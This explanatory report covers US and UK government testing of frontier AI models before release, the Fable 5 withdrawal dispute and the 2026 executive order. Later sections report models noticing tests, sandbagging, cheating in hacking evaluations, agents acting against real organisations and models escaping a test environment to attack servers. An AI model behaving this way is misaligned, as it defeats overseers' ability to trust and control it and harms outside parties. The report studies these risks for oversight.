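# Government review of frontier AI models before release, and whether officials' requests to withdraw a model work

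## What is a pre-release review, and what would make a withdrawal request effective?

On 12 June 2026, US officials asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to fix or withdraw a model it had released three days earlier. The company left it running, but that evening an order from the Commerce Department led it to switch the model off for everyone. Governments have only recently begun to examine AI models before their public release, and in the United States they do so by agreement with the developers. Officials' powers over a model they object to are much less settled, and they often start by asking the developer to act.

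A pre-release review is testing of a model by or for a government before the public can use it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mainly responsible for this testing. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A review produces findings, and under the American agreements any change a company makes in response is voluntary. An official who wants more must ask for it or find a legal power to order it. A withdrawal request is an official's request, without a legal order, that a company take a released model out of use.

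### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

Reviews concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, so the threshold rises as the field advances. When the White House drew up the first company commitments in 2023, it applied them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase highlighted by the

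Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023). Read literally, that wording excludes models that only match what competitors already sell.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. They can be most of the difference between a model sold to the public and one its maker considers too dangerous to sell. Fable 5, the model in the June dispute, ran on an underlying model, Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic considered Mythos-class models too good at hacking for general release, and offered Fable 5 as the version with safeguards added.

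A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks, so it gives its user something close to the unprotected model. A narrow jailbreak works only in particular cases. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak at issue in June amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws in it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It also conceded that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find universal ones in time. Anthropic therefore aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to produce,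 and it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it detect the ones that succeeded.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying that perfection is impossible. But many specialists in AI security say the same, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*: every current model is open to some form of jailbreak, and nobody knows a technical fix. If they are right, an official cannot sensibly ask for a model that no one can jailbreak. The demand has to be about degree, meaning how wide the bypass is and how much uplift it gives. (Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the best alternative available.)

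A withdrawal request also works only if the developer can still take the model back. Anthropic can do this because its models stay on servers that it or its cloud partners control, and customers use them over the internet. The company received the June order at 5.21 p.m. and had both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline by 10 p.m. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and run the weights, the learned numbers that the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described as "the most essential part of an AI system". These developers cannot recall the copies even if they agree to a request, so officials have to ask before the model is released.

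Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to selected users first and to the public later, eases this problem somewhat. It splits the release decision into smaller ones, so officials can object to the next stage instead of demanding the withdrawal of a model that millions of people already use.

### How the United States came to test models

The American arrangements began in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release, in part through independent experts. The promise covered security testing in general and gave no government body a right to test the systems. Later that year, President Biden issued an executive order that required testing under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law written to make industry supply the military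 in an emergency. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

The US AI Safety Institute, the testing body that followed Biden's order, continued after the order ended. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

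In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the work changed little. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, described the same core task of testing for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which had renegotiated its two older agreements, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Every major American developer now took part, though CAISI still had no permanent basis in statute.

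By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not report how many evaluations led a company to change, delay or drop a release, which would be a better measure of their effect. According to the announcement, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Companies provide these more dangerous versions under voluntary agreements.

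In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the statutes a president might use to compel review and found none that clearly fits. They argued that developers still have reasons to accept a testing window of two or three weeks before release. In their view, a company that skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks would be hard to defend in public, and a voluntary scheme that works is the best protection against a compulsory one. Trump, in whose administration Dean Ball had briefly served, later took the same approach. The framework he signed on 2 June 2026 called on companies to let agencies check powerful systems before launch, but left participation voluntary.

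### The first Mythos release

Cabinet members suddenly became interested in pre-release review in April 2026 because of AI models' hacking abilities. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic announced the same day, was an unusually strict staged release. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.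 Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) largely supported the company's claims. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a type of task no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

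Some people thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was excessive. Epoch AI, a research group that compiled the public evidence, relayed their main argument, which was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This shows that another model soon had similar hacking ability, but not that Mythos Preview was harmless. UK AISI had estimated in February 2026 that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and it found that both models substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The sceptics' comparison still matters for withdrawal, because if two companies sell the same ability, withdrawing one company's model leaves the ability available from the other.

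On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks to warn them about it and similar models. Three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out" (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). Anthropic had given a different reason in its announcement, saying that it first needed better safeguards. Both reasons may be true, since the company had been talking to officials before the launch.

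The Treasury and other agencies were themselves interested in using Mythos, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) when Bessent met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that month. By the end of April the White House was opposing a plan to widen access from about 50 organisations to about 120. One reason was security. Another, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), was concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new users without slowing the government's own use. "Compute is not a constraint", the company replied in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The concern about computing power was a customer's objection as much as a regulator's, which complicates any later claim that officials were acting on safety grounds alone.

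### From advice to order

Officials can press a company with very different degrees of force, and its agreement means something different at each.

Advice is the mildest outcome of a review. In 2024, the US institute planned to send Anthropic and OpenAI suggestions that the companies would be free to reject. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview also ended with advice, but for possible victims of attack, whom it urged to install security updates and control access to their systems.

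In a request, officials name a result they want, and the company may refuse. OpenAI described one when it introduced its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026. It had shown the government its plans, and "at their request" it began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Quartz (2026) judged that the arrangement went beyond the voluntary framework of 2 June because it ended in an access list that the government had curated.

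In a request with a threat, officials also state or hint at what will happen if the company refuses. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks before the Fable 5 order, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic described what may be the same episode to Herrera and Nolan but mentioned no threat. The source said the government asked the company to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and it quickly did. Outsiders will often have to classify such exchanges using accounts from people with a stake in how the exchange looks.

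Officials can use calls, letters, public criticism or hints of later action to get a result they have not ordered. This is informal persuasion, which American lawyers call jawboning.

A formal order is a binding instruction issued under a stated legal power, with penalties for disobedience. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was a formal order that required Anthropic to get government approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. The United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

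### Three senses of "effective"

People who disagree about whether withdrawal requests work are often using different measures of success. The easiest to observe is whether the company complies. By that measure, the request to cut off the telecommunications firm worked and the request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 did not. But officials can take credit only if the company would not have done the same thing anyway. Treating Hassett's remark about Mythos Preview as evidence that official persuasion worked means assuming that Anthropic would otherwise have released a model it had itself described as too dangerous. Compliance under threat should also be counted separately, since it may be due more to the threat than to the request.

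A withdrawal request can also be called effective if it reduces the risk. A company can comply fully without reducing the risk if attackers can get the same help elsewhere or already have what they need. Anthropic argued in June that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak, while officials held that no other model on the market had reached the Mythos level. This disagreement is about uplift, and testing can in principle settle it. Any reduction in risk also has to be weighed against the loss to defenders, who lose the model too. Anthropic had built Project Glasswing on the premise that defenders would gain a great deal from it.

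In the third sense, a request is effective if cooperation between the company and the government survives it. Reviews depend on that cooperation because CAISI sees unreleased models only for as long as developers choose to show them. Ball and Frazier warned that companies would pull back if they came to think that "cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership". After the June order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Nolan's readers that developers might become less open with the government about future models. Officials whose request succeeds today could therefore lose early access to the next model. That loss would be hard to detect, since a company can honour its agreement while handing over less, or later.

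The government can also lose trust in a developer. In the spring, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in the company, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 reached the public.

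## How do government testers examine a model before release?

Testers can examine only what a developer shows them, so a review starts with a negotiation over access. The agreed terms limit how much the results can prove.

### What the developer hands over

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its replies, sometimes along with its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets testers train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter the internal states directly. Deeper access helps testers find dangerous abilities that prompting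 misses, since they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. It also reveals information that a competitor or thief could use. Outside testers often get only black-box access.

Government testers can get far more access than a customer has. From May 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Testers could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor users, and OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with supplying non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic gave US and UK government testers access to its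 models at various stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Real attackers have none of these advantages, so testers find weaknesses faster than attackers would. Some of those weaknesses would be very hard to reach from outside.

Testers may also receive company documents, which can cover the training data, the settings in which the company will run the model, the company's own test results, and the design of its safeguards. The amount companies share varies greatly. Sometimes a company gives only an assurance, which the tester has to take on trust. OpenAI, for example, assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

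Time also limits what testers can do. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private safety lab, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the June 2026 executive order, the US government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to covered models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Charnock and colleagues found that with three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. A long window also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work on an old version. OpenAI and UK AISI partly avoided this problem by testing continuously from May through the August release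 of GPT-5.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model's score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. They call this work elicitation. Much of it goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and helps it work through long tasks. In one experiment in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a leading model's success on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed. (Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, and testers use them to ration computing effort.)

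Results also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. UK AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated network attack. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more. A published score therefore probably understates what a model can do, and a well-funded attacker with months to work may get more out of the same model than testers did in a week.

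Testers often work on versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so their results are easy to misread. A high hacking score from such a test shows what the model can do without its full safeguards. Whether the public can use that ability depends on the safeguards, which need a separate test.

### Testing for hacking

UK AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, which tests one skill at a time, the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps.

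Mythos Preview completely took over the simulated company network three times, but in only ten attempts. By the usual statistical method, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10. The product name had not changed, so anyone relying on the April evaluation would have been using results for a weaker model.

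In July 2026 the British and American institutes together examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had first tested models together in late 2024. They tested Kimi K3 on the same company network and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. In each task, the model must turn a given flaw into a working attack.

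| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

CAISI (2026) called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They had disabled the American models' safeguards for the comparison, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This may matter more for judging the risk than the gap in skill does, since a customer could use whatever hacking ability Kimi K3 had without a jailbreak.

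The testers concluded from the single complete takeover that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. UK AISI had said much the same about Mythos Preview three months earlier.

### How CAISI compares models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, tried to answer a broader question: how far behind the frontier is it? CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined them with a method from educational testing, item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

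p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the table of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 level with GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

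DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of only about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. A developer can choose benchmarks that suit its model, and the answers to public benchmarks can leak into training data. CAISI included two sets of tasks that were not public, and committed to its list of tests before it had the results. That commitment was valuable because CAISI's superiors have a stake in the answer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, declared that "American AI dominates" in NIST's 2025 announcement of an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

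The method's weakness is its assumption that one number can describe a model's ability in every field. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest (97% against 100%) but solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against GPT-5.5's 71%. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the hacking comparison matters far more than the average. UK AISI measured hacking alone and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

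### Testing for biological and autonomous abilities

Biology tests measure steps toward making a weapon, because testers can't ask a model to make one and see whether it works. UK AISI has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and the best models now do considerably better. The institute also has models write laboratory protocols, which other AI models mark out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Laboratory staff then tried some of the protocols to check whether the marks were valid.

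The most informative test measures uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is strong evidence that the models help with planning, but weaker evidence that they help people make weapons, since a person with a good protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Methods for these studies are still unsettled. According to NIST, CAISSI (formerly CAISI) has a draft guide to evaluating uplift open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

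Tests of autonomy measure what a model could do without human direction. UK AISI's RepliBench breaks self-replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers, into simplified tasks such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They did worse at the later stages, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

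In a newer type of test, testers observe what a model chooses to do when it has the chance. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute had a particular reason to look for this because in July, agents in one of its hacking exercises had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI had left the internet connected and the developers' filters off to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm but concluded that testers must now justify internet access each time. Tighter controls will make testing safer and probably a little less realistic.

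### Testing the safeguards

To test safeguards, UK AISI's staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that the company's policies forbid. As of December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. To compare the strength of safeguards, the institute also records how long an expert takes to break them. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. Safeguards on other topics were often much easier to break, even on the same model.

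Testers report their findings to the company while testing is still under way. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in 2025, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement rules or the training of its filters, and UK AISI then attacked the new version. UK AISI judged that, by the end, an attacker would need sophisticated techniques and would set off so many warnings while developing them that OpenAI would probably close the account. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

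These are good results, though OpenAI chose which ones to publish. It described many fixes but no case in which a finding delayed a launch.

### What it proves when testers find nothing

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. An unsuccessful search proves much less, and some arithmetic shows how much less. Suppose that testers spend 3,000 hours attacking a model and find no universal jailbreak. Let p be the chance that any one hour of work produces one, and assume that the hours are independent of each other and equally promising. The chance of finding nothing in all 3,000 is

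(1 − p)^3,000

The upper limit for p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%. If p were any higher, the testers would have needed luck of less than one in twenty to come away with nothing. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the solution is p ≈ 3/3,000, or one discovery per 1,000 hours. (Statisticians know this as the rule of three.)

If members of the public then spent a million hours trying, they would make about 1,000 discoveries at the limiting rate. The true number could well be zero, but 3,000 hours of testing cannot rule out 1,000. To bring the limit down to one expected discovery, testers would need to spend three million hours without finding anything, which is about 1,500 people working full time for a year. OpenAI reported just over 5,000 hours of testing for its biological safeguards in 2025, across three campaigns. Even if none of those hours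 had produced a discovery, the limit would still have been about 600 discoveries in a million hours. Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 supports a similar limit.

The arithmetic assumes that hours are independent, but testers share methods, and one person's tenth hour builds on the previous nine. If 30 people worked 100 hours each, and success depended mainly on who was trying, the sample would be closer to 30 than to 3,000. The testers could then say only that fewer than about 10% of people like them would succeed. They would also miss an attack that takes 200 hours of sustained work if nobody worked that long.

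An average hour of public effort should yield far less than an hour of the testers' work, because most users have less skill, no inside information, and accounts that the company can close. But there are many more users than testers, their ideas are more varied, and one person who succeeds can tell everyone else. Attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a month of attempts by a computer program is hard to compare with any number of human hours.

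Finally, the calculation applies to one fixed system. When the company repairs a weakness or adds a feature, the earlier hours of testing no longer count in full, and strictly speaking the testers have to start again.

Even if all of these problems were solved and everyone accepted the figure of one per 1,000 hours, there would be no agreed pass mark to compare it with. At the start of 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The June order provides for a classified threshold, but that threshold determines which models the government asks to examine, not which are fit for release. Officials who dislike a result therefore have to argue case by case that the risk is too high, and a company that disagrees can cite the same numbers.

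### Models that notice the test, and models that cheat

AI models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and they may behave better when they do. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment and took some precautions to hide where it was, but the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. Apollo Research had raised a related concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in tests might partly reflect its awareness that it was being tested.

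The concern is most serious for tests of what a model chooses to do. A test of skill goes wrong only if the model deliberately holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, and that its detection methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a harder task. By December 2025 it had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to, but its methods may have missed some cases.

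Cheating distorts test results by making a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI checked five models in hacking tests and found that all of them sometimes tried to break the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, so asking them did not help much. UK AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand before they publish a score, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their published results. But the institute warned in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that pressure to work fast could make such checks difficult. Cheating had already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

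### Testing before release and just after

The main advantage of testing before release is that the company can still change the model or its safeguards before anyone outside has used them. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI prior access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A later test could still find problems, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out, but by then the safeguards would already be in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cautioned against reading too much into one decision and noted that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra days before.

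Testers who wait for the release examine the product people actually use, and they do not need the developer's permission. But if they have only an ordinary customer's access, the safeguards hide the model's full ability, and usage limits may keep them from running enough attempts. It is probably best to test both before and after release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, learned how the system worked, and then attacked the released version. Because OpenAI ran the product on its own servers, it could fix the flaws CAISI found for every user at once.

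Some problems appear only with long use. After a 24-hour review, Anthropic's staff were cleared to use Mythos Preview, and the company found the model's most worrying behaviour while monitoring that use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concluded that testing before release remains necessary but that control should depend mainly on staged release and continued monitoring. UK AISI had proposed something similar in 2024, including new tests whenever a model changes significantly.

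Testing a model after release is a much poorer substitute for testing it beforehand when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, though testing quickly still helps. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers released their assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot could still change its plan. However, a former State Department official recalled in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, and that the results then languished inside the government.

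## What does the US review framework of 2026 ask of developers?

Until June 2026, the US government tested frontier models under separate agreements between CAISI and each developer. On 2 June, President Trump added a second arrangement by signing Executive Order 14409, published three days later in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials have not published the framework they wrote to carry out the three-page order, so outsiders have to infer what developers agree to from the order itself, a records lawsuit and remarks by unnamed officials.

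### The text of the order

The review applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. Officials are to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models reach it. Because hacking ability is the only criterion, the review would not cover a model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreement with the developer.

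A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to help secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic had done much the same in April with Project Glasswing, and the order in effect adds earlier access for the government. Public release comes later, and the order sets no date or condition for it.

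The signed order has a window of 30 days, down from 90 in a draft. Industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, not at public release as news reports often say. If those partners then have it to themselves for a month, the government will have first seen it up to two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still satisfy the wording. In a week, reviewers could usually run only the tests they already have.

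Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They only have to consult NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI, NIST's testing office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical jobs such as building the benchmark, and with what resources. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments.

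### How voluntary is it?

The order calls the framework voluntary and describes what developers "would be able to" do under it. A separate clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Read alone, that clause seems to promise that no company will need the government's permission to release a model.

The no-licensing clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the no-licensing clause. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a power outside the order, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that episode might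 affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme.

TechTarget pointed out that nobody yet knew whether review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts. The order does not make review a condition of a contract. But a company that wants the Pentagon as a customer may not feel free to refuse the NSA access to its new model, even if officials never mention a contract.

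The order also sets no pass mark, gives the government no power to delay a release, and includes no procedure for asking a developer to narrow or withdraw a model if a review goes badly. It does not require the government to give its reasons, although officials are to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The framework has not been published, so the public cannot check whether it fills these gaps.

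### What officials finished in August

Officials had until 1 August to write the framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that they had met the deadline, but would not describe the framework. The official said the fact that things are unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios first reported the remark, and Protect Democracy quotes it in its *Complaint* (2026), the opening document in the records lawsuit. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also withheld the testing metrics and the date companies would start using them. CBS News reported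 that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

Government records later confirmed that the document exists and gave its title, date and length, but its contents are known only from reports. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), a case summary from Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the framework would leave out open-weight models, for which early review matters most. The order itself does not make this distinction. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out when the government previewed the framework, which is consistent with Protect Democracy's description but does not confirm it.

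Outsiders also don't know whether the reviewers look at anything besides hacking skill. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI invited to investigate, counted about 700 AI agents in the attack. Protect Democracy argued that safety researchers working on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the federal review tests for it. A benchmark of hacking ability would probably have shown that the models could carry out such an attack, but the order mentions no test of whether a model would start one unprompted.

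### Trusted partners and GOLD EAGLE

The use of trusted partners is meant to give defenders a head start, as in Project Glasswing. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that officials should help to get such tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But officials have published no criteria for choosing partners. An organisation they pass over cannot learn why, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software have no evident way to apply.

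Early access has commercial value too, since partners can build on a model before their competitors see it. Organisations therefore have a reason to lobby to be chosen as partners. This is one reason the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing them, based on the functions an organisation performs.

Partners with powerful models may scan the same program, report the same flaw, and overwhelm the program's maintainers with duplicate reports. The order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning, check reported flaws, and set priorities for repairing them. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client note from the law firm K&L Gates.

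GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software, is separate from the model review and has no part in deciding whether a model is ready for release. A developer could take part in either one without the other. The White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun to collect and rank flaws, but did not name any participating company or publish the terms.

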